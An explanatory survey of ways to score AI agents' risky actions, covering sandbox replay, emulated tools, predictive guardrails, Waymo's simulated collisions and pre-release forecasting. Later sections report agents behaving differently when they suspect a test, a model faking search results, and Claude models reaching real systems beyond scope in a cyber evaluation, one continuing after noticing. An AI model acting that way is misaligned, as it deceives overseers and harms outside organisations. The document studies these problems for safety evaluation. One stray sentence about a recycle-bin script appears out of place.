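A driver can't verify what the surrounding cars will do next, so *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests actions against several versions of the traffic. Its agent, the language model GPT-6 Astra, drives in a highway simulator by choosing whether to change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down, or do none of these. After an episode, the method returns to a critical moment and tests every available action from a copy of the state saved before the agent acted.

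The sandbox runs each action under four traffic conditions. One leaves the traffic unchanged, and the other three scale features of the surrounding vehicles' motion. After the action, one of two continuation policies takes over, either following the car ahead at a safe distance or always picking the move with the lowest estimated risk. Each run lasts four seconds in total. Testing five actions takes up to 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 runs.

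An action survives a traffic condition if at least one of the two policies avoids a collision. The score is

q = share of traffic conditions in which neither policy avoids a collision

Guo and colleagues call an action recoverable if q is 0 and dangerous if q is 0.5 or more. With four conditions, only a single failure (q = 0.25) counts as uncertain.

In one stored case, the agent had a serious threat directly ahead. Moving to the right lane let it continue without a collision under all four conditions, while the other four actions, including slowing down, led to a collision in every run. When the agent later met a similar situation, it first chose to slow down, but the stored result prompted it to reconsider and move right.

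The evidence that these tests improve driving is weak. With them, the agent completed 75 of 90 episodes without a collision (83.3 percent), only four more than when the model's own reflections on past episodes replaced them (78.9 percent).

As a risk score, q can be much too low, because it is calculated as if whichever policy works will be in control. Suppose that after some action, the car-following policy crashes under all four traffic conditions and the risk-minimizing policy never does. Then q is 0 and the action counts as recoverable, although half of the eight runs ended in a crash. The script that restores everything in the recycle bin has the same weakness. The four traffic conditions also count equally, even if some are more common on real roads. So q = 0.25 means that the action failed one test in four, and the actual chance of a crash may be far from 25 percent.

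### Waymo's simulated contacts

Six years earlier, Waymo had used a similar method on real roads. Trained operators in its self-driving cars could take over at any time, and whenever one did, nobody could observe what the car would have done by itself. Similarly, when a user stops an agent's command halfway, the logs don't show what the rest of the command would have done.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) used simulation to estimate what would have happened if human operators had not taken over from the car. For each takeover, the researchers ran the car's software forward from its recorded position and speed, and checked whether its simulated path crossed anyone else's recorded path. The data covered 6.1 million miles driven with operators in the Phoenix area in 2019, and 65,000 miles driven there without them up to September 2020.

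Paths could cross in the simulation even where real road users might have avoided a collision. In one hypothetical case in the report, the car begins to brake for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps driving at the original speed. In the simulation, the software carries on braking, and the car behind, still following its recorded path, drives into it. A real driver would probably have slowed. So wherever paths crossed, Schwall and colleagues replaced the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake and swerve, calibrated on real collisions and near-collisions.

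More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, which brought the total to 47 with the 18 that really happened. Counting only real contacts would have missed five of the eight that were serious enough that an airbag deployed or would have been expected to.

Schwall and colleagues simulated each takeover with the software version that was driving at the time. They argue that using the newest version would have been misleading, because Waymo had improved it by learning from those same takeovers. A developer who scores an agent's old actions by letting a newer model continue from them would have the same problem.

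The main weakness for measuring risk is that Waymo's models of other road users were deterministic. Real drivers differ in how fast they react, which can decide whether two cars touch, but Waymo used a single response to each situation for simplicity. Every takeover therefore counted as either a contact or no contact, which hid small probabilities of contact. If 10,000 takeovers (an invented number) each carried a 0.1 percent chance of a collision, we would expect 10 collisions, but simulating them with a model of a typical driver could easily produce none. The report mentions probabilistic outcomes as a more complex alternative.

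According to the companion paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo used a closed test track to check its simulator's assumptions, for example that a real car brakes as hard as the simulated one. The company also held that neither simulation nor real driving could by itself show that the cars were ready.

Later, Waymo had enough driving without operators to count real outcomes. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, examined a million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It found no reported injuries and two collisions comparable to those in a national database of police-recorded crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Since no operator could intervene on those trips, there were no takeovers to simulate.

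## Can a predicted outcome replace an executed one?

A sandbox can run an action only if someone has built the environment the action needs, and building stand-ins for mail servers, payment systems and other outside services can take a lot of work. Developers can skip that work by predicting what the action would do. They can ask a language model to simulate the tools, train a network to predict the state that follows an action, or use past trajectories to calculate how often agents in a similar situation went on to do something unsafe.

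### Emulated tools

Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early and influential emulator, in 2023. The agent under test issued its tool calls as usual, and GPT-4 made up the results. The test set had 144 cases and 311 tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that emulation took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged 68.8 percent of the failures ToolEmu identified to be realistic.

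The other 31.2 percent is the share of ToolEmu's alarms that were false, though Li and colleagues call it a false positive rate. It doesn't measure how many harmless runs ToolEmu flagged or how many real failures it missed. Emulators in general may miss real failures, since Li and colleagues found that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently report higher rates of unsafe behaviour.

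An emulator also has no real folder to delete. If an agent deletes old_exports without reading it, the emulator can simulate the deletion without generating the folder's contents. A developer could prompt it to generate those contents 50 times, producing something like 50 perturbed copies, but they would reflect the model's predictions about what such folders hold. If 25 of them included the only copy of a file, the estimated risk would be 0.5, even though counts of real workspaces gave 0.2.

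Emulation has since spread from testing to training. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, calls emulation the dominant way to extend reinforcement learning to tool use, because real services are costly to maintain. Its examples include a 1.5-billion-parameter model that simulates more than 20,000 tools.

### Right reply, wrong state

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines a language world model as a language model that predicts the next observation from a description of the environment, the history and the proposed action. It also notes that deleting a file can change the environment without producing informative output. A typical delete command prints nothing when it succeeds, so a language world model can correctly predict empty output even if it has lost track of what is on the disk.

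In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's source code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state, and a program then executed the call to get the correct answer. The test used 400 calls from 167 environments.

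The models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99 percent of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36 to 72 percent for calls that made one change and at most 4 percent for calls that made five. For four of the models, 50 to 64 percent of the wrong state predictions on calls with three or more changes came with exactly the right reply, so an agent working in such an emulator would see no sign of the error.

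The strict scoring counted even a wrong timestamp as a failure, although such an error would rarely affect a harm check, and the main results come from models with extended reasoning switched off. But Liu and colleagues also found that models tend to miss an action's side effects, which matter a great deal for a risk score. An emulator might correctly predict the removal of all 212 files in old_exports but miss the links elsewhere on the disk that break as a result.

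Emulators can also make a dangerous action look harmless by refusing it. According to *GlobeBench* (2026), Liu and colleagues' analysis includes simulators that invent a rule violation and block an action the real system would have accepted. If an emulator wrongly reports that the agent lacks permission to delete the folder, every file will still be there when harm is checked.

One remedy is to let the emulator return only results that the scenario's designers specified in advance, as *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) does. This keeps the emulator consistent, but it can't reveal a harm that the designers didn't think of. Another remedy is to simulate the tools in ordinary code, as *MCP-Persona* (2026) does for 14 tools from the workplace app Lark. The paper checks the simulated tools by reconstructing the state before each of 50 real interactions and comparing the simulated replies with the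 real ones. The simulated replies were about three times as similar to the real ones as a baseline's were, but similar replies alone don't establish that the state changed correctly.

### Counting where past trajectories led

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) reduces every situation to a few true-or-false facts that an expert considers relevant to safety, instead of predicting the result of each tool call. For a household agent, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than a set limit. Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe, such as a stove left on for too long with nobody in the kitchen.

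ProbGuard then counts how often past trajectories moved from one state to another:

P(next state j | current state i) = (moves from i to j + 1) / (all moves out of i + number of allowed next states)

The added 1 gives every possible move a probability above zero, even if nobody has seen it yet. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses it to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

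The calculation covers any number of future steps. Suppose that an agent facing an unread folder did something else first in 70 of 100 logged moves, read the folder in 24, and deleted it unread in 6. (These figures are invented, and for simplicity the example leaves out the added 1.) The chance of an unread deletion at the next step is 0.06, but after doing something else the agent faces the same choice again. If r is the chance that it eventually deletes the folder unread, then

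r = 0.06 + 0.70 × r, so r = 0.06/0.30 = 0.20

The probability of staying safe is therefore 0.80, which leaves a 0.20 probability of not staying safe. If one in five such folders holds an only copy, the risk of losing data is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. The probability of staying safe describes a situation rather than an action, so scoring an action would mean comparing the state it leads to with the state after a safe default. If the expert hadn't listed "has read the folder" among the facts, deletions made with and without reading it would get the same score.

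Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on seven simulated traffic scenarios with Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. With the threshold at 0.3, ProbGuard warned of every violation, between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and raised no false alarms on safe runs. It raised false alarms on 75 percent of safe runs at 0.5 and on all of them at 0.7, where its earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead.

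Here a "false alarm" is any warning in a run that ended without a violation. Some of these warnings may still have been correct about the risk, and a developer would have to rerun the traffic many times from the flagged moments to find out.

The household tests used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model:

| Response to a low probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
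| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the stricter threshold prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but also most of its useful work. Warning the agent instead balanced safety and usefulness much better.

Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 trajectories. They calculated that they would need between 185 and 1,016 trajectories to be 95 percent confident that the driving estimates were within 0.1 of the true probability. That guarantee would cover only errors from limited sampling. More trajectories won't correct the estimate if the agent's behaviour depends on something that the chosen facts leave out.

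### Immediate hazards and risks that build up

An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared workspace, and later create a public link to the folder. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why its system gives every proposed action two scores. The immediate-hazard score estimates whether the action would cause harm right away, and the prefix-risk score estimates whether the trajectory is heading towards harm.

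DreamGuard keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the trajectory and updates it at each step with a small recurrent network. Given a proposed action, it predicts what the summary would be afterwards and calculates both scores from that prediction. It is fast because it doesn't write out the predicted state in words. A check takes 25 milliseconds on average, while the guards in the same comparison that reason with a language model can take several seconds.

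To train the prefix-risk score, Lin and colleagues give each step shortly before a hazard a target that shrinks with distance:

target = exp(−(steps until the hazard − 1)/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how quickly the target shrinks. If ρ is 2, the targets one, two and three steps before the hazard are 1, 0.61 and 0.37. The hazardous step itself also gets 1, and every step of a trajectory without a hazard gets 0. The early steps of the file leak would therefore have high targets if the agent went on to create the public link, and 0 if it happened to stop first. The network learns an average over similar trajectories, so this luck largely cancels out if there are enough of them, as it does in resampling. If there are only a few, the network's predictions partly reflect luck.

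DreamGuard smooths the prefix-risk scores with a moving average and an average over recent steps, then combines them with the immediate-hazard score:

combined score = 1 − (1 − w₁ × hazard) × (1 − w₂ × moving average) × (1 − w₃ × recent average)

The weights w are chosen in calibration. If all of them are 1 and the three inputs are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.62. The score is useful for ranking actions, but 0.62 doesn't mean a 62 percent risk. It would if the inputs were the probabilities of three independent causes of harm, but both averages come from the same prefix-risk scores, so the formula counts much of the same evidence twice.

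DreamGuard blocks an action if its immediate-hazard score is too high, and puts it on hold if the combined score is too high. Lin and colleagues trained it and set its thresholds on a single benchmark, SafetyDrift, in which risk builds up over several steps. They then tested it on other runs from SafetyDrift and on three benchmarks that it hadn't seen:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
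|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On SafetyDrift, successful warnings came an average of 3.63 steps before the hazard. The result is impressive, but the test set seems small, because all the rates that Lin and colleagues report for catching and flagging runs on this benchmark are multiples of 1/27. The drop on the other benchmarks is a better guide to what to expect in a new workplace before anyone recalibrates the thresholds.

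Both scores contributed. Without the immediate-hazard score, the share of unsafe ASSE-Security runs the system caught fell from 77.2 to 37.5 percent. Removing the prefix-risk score raised that share to 83.4 percent, but the system then flagged 24.9 percent of safe runs.

### Do predictions make agents safer?

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether receiving predictions makes agents act more safely. They compared agents without predictions, agents that could request one and ignore it (advisory), and agents whose actions had to pass a predictor before execution (binding). When a binding predictor blocked an action, the agent had to propose another. By default, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

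The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which scores both how well an agent stays within limits on tools, resources and information and how much of its task it completes. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, for which the table gives the percentage of runs confirmed as both successful and safe. Each cell lists the results without predictions, with advisory predictions and with binding ones.

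| Model | Safety adherence, digital | Task completion, digital | Safe successes, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

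On the digital tasks, advisory predictions lowered safety adherence for Qwen and GLM, while binding predictions raised it for all four models. On the household tasks, binding predictions helped Gemini a great deal, made GLM worse and changed little for the others.

Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6 Terra never requested a prediction on the household tasks, yet its rate of safe successes fell from 27.5 to 22.0 percent when predictions were available. The predictions themselves can't have caused that drop, although offering them might have. GLM's loss of 1.9 points with advice on the digital tasks could also be noise, since Qwen's score without predictions varied by two points between test configurations. Qwen's loss is more convincing because it recurred when two other models made the predictions, at 5.9 and 4.8 points.

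On the digital tasks, the agents asked for a prediction in 25 to 47 percent of runs and changed their next proposed action after about nine in ten of the predictions they received. But unsafe actions became safe ones at a recorded rate of between 0 and 20 percent, depending on the model. Some agents treated a favourable prediction as permission. In one run, an agent preparing a compliance filing received a predicted risk of zero and submitted the filing unchanged. The benchmark then recorded an access violation.

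Binding predictions also required many more tokens (the units of text that models process). The average digital task used about 135,000 tokens without predictions, 288,000 with advisory ones and 850,000 with binding ones, which is 6.3 times the number used without predictions. On household tasks, binding predictions raised the average from about 45,000 to 141,000, or 3.2-fold. Much of the increase came from resending the history to the predictor at every check and making the agent replan after each block.

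### Looking further ahead

Zhao, Liu and colleagues also used recorded trajectories to test how well seven predictors could tell whether a particular later action would break a safety rule. They looked up to six actions ahead on the digital tasks and three on the household ones, counting the proposed action as the first. Several predictors caught a much smaller share of the risky actions at later steps than at the first, sometimes with little change in overall accuracy. This can happen because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95 percent accurate without catching any of the risky ones.

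Even a perfect predictor would show part of this decline, because forecasts were scored against a single recorded continuation. If an agent has a 30 percent chance of publishing private data three steps later, the best forecast is 30 percent, but the recording either contains a violation or doesn't. Sampling many continuations and comparing the forecast with their average would distinguish prediction error from randomness in the outcome.

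### Corrupted predictions and executed evidence

To test whether the content of the predictions mattered, Zhao, Liu and colleagues corrupted them in five ways. Four kept the predictor's judgment of whether the action was risky, but deleted the explanation, damaged it or replaced it with irrelevant text. With irrelevant text, Qwen's safety adherence on the digital tasks rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Qwen therefore didn't need a meaningful explanation to stay within its limits, but it seems to have needed one to find an acceptable way to complete the task. The predictions may still have been useful, because the original risk judgment decided which actions could go ahead. Gemini, by contrast, scored lower on both measures when its explanations were missing, irrelevant or damaged.

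The fifth corruption reversed the judgment, so the system allowed actions predicted to be risky and blocked those predicted to be safe. Safety adherence rose to 90.1 for Qwen and 100 for Gemini, while task completion fell to 13.7 and 4.7. Most proposed actions are presumably safe, so the reversed system kept the agents from doing much, which left them few chances to break rules. Safety scores are therefore hard to interpret without task completion scores.

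In a further test, the researchers replaced the predictions with sandbox results. They ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the current state, checked the result against the safety rules, and used that check to decide whether to allow the real action.

| Model | Safety adherence: predicted / executed | Task completion: predicted / executed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 / 84.7 | 82.4 / 78.3 |
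| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 / 73.8 | 77.3 / 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.2 / 82.4 | 88.2 / 89.7 |

Execution helped Gemini by ten points and made almost no difference to the safety of the other two. One likely reason is that each sandbox run covered a single action. Moving an internal file into a shared folder passes such a test, because no harm occurs until someone creates the public link. We can therefore infer little from this result about sandbox replay that lets the agent continue to the end of the episode, or that varies the facts the agent hadn't checked.

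### Where a prediction is good enough

Developers can reasonably use a prediction to choose which actions to run in a sandbox. They should set a low threshold for flagging actions, because a sandbox run can correct a false alarm, but an action that the predictor lets through is never run in the sandbox. At its published thresholds, DreamGuard would have let through nearly 23 percent of the unsafe runs in ASSE-Security. Such a predictor might also be trained on continuations of agents' actions, much as the StreamGuard filter was trained on sampled endings.

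Skipping execution whenever an emulator predicts that an action changes nothing would miss some of the largest changes. Models recognize harmless calls very well, but Liu and colleagues found that many models also predicted no change at all for calls that made five or more changes. Running a random sample of the skipped actions in the sandbox would show how often the emulator misses large changes.

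Prediction is also the only option when nobody can build or copy the environment. If an agent is about to email the wrong price to 3,000 customers, a sandbox can show who would receive the message and what it would contain, but not how many customers would order before the company corrected the mistake. A developer can send the email in the sandbox and predict only the customers' response, preferably from records of earlier pricing errors.

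## How closely do replayed outcomes match real ones?

Rerunning a command in a sandbox avoids errors in predicting what the command will change, but a rerun can still end differently from the live episode it copies. Suppose deleting folders like old_exports destroys the only copy of some files in 20 percent of a developer's reruns but in 26 percent of live cases. Averaging more reruns will reduce the gap if it comes from noise, which pushes results up or down at random. If it comes from bias, which pushes the average in one direction, even 5,000 reruns won't remove it and will only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

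### Where the errors come from

| Source of error | Example | Noise or bias? |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot misses part of the state | A payroll job on another machine reads old_exports, but the sandbox has no such job | Bias, because the job is missing from every rerun |
| The model runs on a different server setup | Slightly different rounding leads the agent to choose a different next command | Noise if the agent's choices keep the same probabilities overall, bias if they don't |
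| Simulated people and services react unlike real ones | A simulated user objects to every deletion within a minute | Bias |
| The harm check misses effects | The check lists missing files but ignores broken links | Bias |
| The agent suspects a test | The agent reviews its deletions more carefully than it would at work | Bias, in either direction |

Chance differences between runs, such as those caused by the model's sampling or a slow network, are noise if they are as common in the sandbox as in live use. But one chance event can affect many reruns. If a developer launches all 50 reruns during one network outage, averaging them won't remove the outage's effect, so it is better to spread them over several days and servers.

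A harm check can bias the estimate even if its mistakes are random:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose a check misses 10 percent of harmful endings and flags 2 percent of harmless ones. For an action with a true risk of 20 percent, the two errors nearly cancel and the measured rate is 19.6 percent. For an action with a true risk of 0.1 percent, the measured rate is about 2.1 percent, which is 21 times too high, because almost all flags are false alarms when harm is this rare.

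### Restored runs compared with live ones

Zhao and colleagues, who study changes to deployed agents, use the name restoration fidelity for their assumption that a restored run has the same probabilities as a live one. They also prove a limit on how far an imperfect restoration can shift the estimated harm rate:

|estimated harm rate − live harm rate| ≤ m × γ

Here m is the share of episodes whose outcomes come from reruns, with the rest read from the log. γ is the largest difference, from any starting point, between a result's probability in a restored run and its probability in a live run. If a developer reruns 40 percent of episodes and γ is 0.05, the error is at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A risk score for a single action comes entirely from reruns, so m is 1 and the error can be as large as 0.05.

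More reruns don't lower this limit. Suppose a developer requires a harm rate below 25 percent and the true rate is 24 percent. If restoration could shift the estimate by one percentage point or more, no test based on the reruns can approve this system more often than it might approve one that fails the requirement.

To measure the error in practice, Zhao and colleagues predicted how often agents would break a written policy after a change to the controls around them. If the change made no difference, they read the outcome from the log. Otherwise, they restored a saved state and let the agent continue. They finalized each prediction before reading the results of live runs on the same tasks.

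| Setting | Episodes rerun | Predicted harm | Live harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell tasks, larger model, first change | 14% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Shell tasks, larger model, second change | 41% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| Shell tasks, smaller model | 40% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Airline bookings | 13% | 49.75% | 49.83% |

For the larger model, both predictions were within 0.015 of the live rate, the margin set in advance, even after allowing for sampling error. Live harm was higher than predicted in all four comparisons, by 0.001 to 0.008, and the 90 percent intervals for the two largest gaps exclude zero. The restored runs therefore seem to have understated harm slightly.

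The match is close partly because most of the outcomes came from the log. If the reruns caused the whole gap, they understated harm by about six percentage points for the first change and two for the second. The true figures may be lower, since live runs also differ from logged ones by chance. But a score for one action has no logged outcomes to dilute its errors, so six points is a more cautious estimate of how far off it could be than 0.8.

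Zhao and colleagues also checked only that the restored files matched. Under an earlier protocol, states restored from partway through an episode failed even these checks in all ten trials.

### The wrong workspace and the wrong server

One experiment shows what happens when a test leaves out shared state. A first agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and a second agent then took over the same workspace for up to eight. The second agent broke the policy in 11.5 percent of 1,600 live relays. When it started the same tasks in a clean workspace, the rate rose to 17.8 percent because the first agent's changes were missing. When it started from a snapshot of the workspace the first agent left, the rate was about 11.8 percent.

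In this case, the missing state made the agent look more dangerous than it was. A developer would make the opposite error by multiplying the two agents' separate rates to estimate how often both break the policy. The product is about 2 percent, but both agents broke the policy in 8.5 percent of relays.

A different server setup can also change what an agent does. With the same inputs and random seeds, the same model reproduced all 99 recorded episodes that Zhao and colleagues tried. After a change to the server's numerical routines it reproduced only two, and after a change in numerical precision only one. These mismatches rule out exact replay across the setups, but they don't show that the harm rate changed, because a model can write different commands in nearly every episode and still cause harm equally often. A developer has to compare the harm rates before and after the change over many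 episodes to see whether they differ.

### Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

OpenAI has compared resampled answers with later deployment on a much larger scale, though mostly for chatbot text. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model answer conversations that real users had started with an earlier model, and used the answers to forecast how often the new model would misbehave.

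The researchers removed identifying information from recent traffic, picked user messages at random, and cut off each conversation after the chosen message. The new model then wrote the next answer. A grading model labelled these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing a tool's results, and the share of answers with each label was the forecast for that misbehaviour's rate after release. Once the new model was released, the same grading model labelled real traffic for comparison. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

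In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them. The comparison method, which used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in seven. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 answers, and even a rough forecast could put most of them in the right order. A simple baseline assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer than this baseline for 11 of the 20 types, but it wasn't better on average. It did better mainly where behaviour had changed, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

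The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues traced the errors by changing one thing at a time. First they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and compared the resulting rate with its real one. The model and the type of traffic were the same, so the gap came mostly from differences between the test system and the live one. They then compared these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, which isolated the effect of the older conversations. The test system caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

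They suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the live one, and say they have since fixed it. If they are right, the worst errors came from bias, which more sampling would not have removed. Starting from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, also raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

These results are limited evidence about agents' actions. The simulation generated a single answer at a time, and the same graders produced both the forecast and the "real" rate. If the graders missed a kind of misbehaviour, they would miss it in both, and the forecast would still look accurate. The researchers also finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before they looked at the outcomes.

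### Making simulated tools convincing

For agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding episodes from OpenAI staff. A language model simulated the tools. It had access to the original episode and to past responses to similar tool calls. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the date of the episode, and read from network services without changing them.

Another model then saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. A perfect simulation would fool it half the time. The simulation fooled it 11.6 percent of the time without the extra aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them. The aids made the simulation more realistic, but this result doesn't show that the simulator kept the right files on disk, because the tests of emulators showed that a reply can be convincing even when the state is wrong.

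The simulator's access to the original episode also helps less when the new model takes different actions from the original agent. Risk estimates often depend on those actions. If the original agent never emptied the recycle bin, the log contains no reply to that command, and the simulator has to make one up.

### When the agent suspects a test

An agent's beliefs about oversight can change its behaviour even when its task stays the same. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the prompt to tell an agent that a safety check could end its run. The check ended 181 of 400 runs, compared with 153 when it was unannounced. Replays of unannounced runs had predicted even fewer, so they understated how often the check would end a run. Harm occurred in ten runs in each condition. The extra text in the prompt may also have affected the agent in ways other than making it anticipate the check.

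Most tests are easy to recognize as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify recorded episodes as evaluations or real use. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of the episodes in each group of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py were often the clues. The rate for simulated deployments was close to the rate for real traffic. These results show whether a model can recognize a test when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted while working.

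System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, include more direct measurements of spontaneous suspicion. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that researchers also searched that model's internal activity for signs of suspicion. In 6.5 percent of turns, they found suspicion that the model didn't express, and in 0.8 percent, suspicion that appeared only in its writing. Searching transcripts for the word "test" would therefore miss most of the suspicion.

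*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the newest figures, which are higher, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of that model's audit transcripts, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures were 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. To correct a risk score, a developer needs to know both the direction and the size of the effect on behaviour, and cheema objects that the card reports neither.

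Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of test recognition modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, using a task with a tempting shortcut. When one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. An estimate of how much suspicion changes one model's behaviour may therefore be useless for its successor.

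Other evidence suggests the opposite. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with roughly similar cases from real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases, the models wrote that they were being tested.

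The likely explanation is that the agent guessed the wrong purpose in many runs. It succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs where it correctly inferred a test of respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 percent of runs where it inferred a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because ignoring a suspicious message is the right response in such a test. Since the error depends on which purpose the agent infers, a developer can't correct for test recognition by adding a fixed amount to every risk score.

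Sandbox replay of a single recorded command avoids this problem unless the model has to continue afterwards. For harms that are visible immediately, such as the loss of an only copy, this is a good reason to prefer replay over sampled continuations. (A trained agent might also exploit test recognition deliberately, which is a separate danger.)

### Realism and containment

Connecting a sandbox to real services would be the simplest way to make it realistic, but a risky action could then cause the harm the developer is trying to estimate. Williams and colleagues write that copying all the outside state may be infeasible, and that letting an unreleased model act on live systems defeats the purpose of testing it before release.

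In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise.

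Anthropic notes that a model can't tell from a realistic-looking target that it has left the simulation, because good simulations also contain realistic targets. Realism makes a contained test more informative, but it also makes it harder for the agent to notice if containment fails. One of the three models continued even after recognizing that a system was real, while another stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

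Anthropic suggests that the incidents might not have happened if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope. Such a list makes sense for a hacking exercise, but when measuring everyday behaviour, it might show the agent that it is being tested. A developer should therefore block outside connections at the network level, which works whatever the agent believes, and test the block before any runs. The prompt can then stay as it was in live use. The blocked services still need believable stand-ins, because an agent that gets an error from every outside service may become suspicious.

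Basing tests on real work also helps. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from transcripts of real internal use, and it accepts that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

### Checking the scores against live cases

A developer can judge how far to trust risk scores by comparing them with live outcomes. The developer first sets aside a random sample of live actions that played no part in building the sandbox, its perturbed copies or their weights, then scores these actions and finalizes the scores before anyone looks at the outcomes.

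The next step is to sort the actions into bands by score and compare the expected number of harms in each band with the number that occurred. The figures in this example are invented:

| Risk score | Actions | Average score | Harms expected | Harms observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 4,000 | 0.2% | 8 | 21 |
| 1% to 10% | 800 | 4% | 32 | 36 |
| Above 10% | 200 | 25% | 50 | 47 |
| Total | 5,000 | 1.8% | 90 | 104 |

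Chance could explain the difference between the totals, and the two upper bands look fine. But the lowest band has more than twice as many harms as expected. If its scores were right, 21 or more harms would occur only about once in 10,000 such samples. The sandbox probably lacks something that those 21 actions damaged, so the developer should look at each of them.

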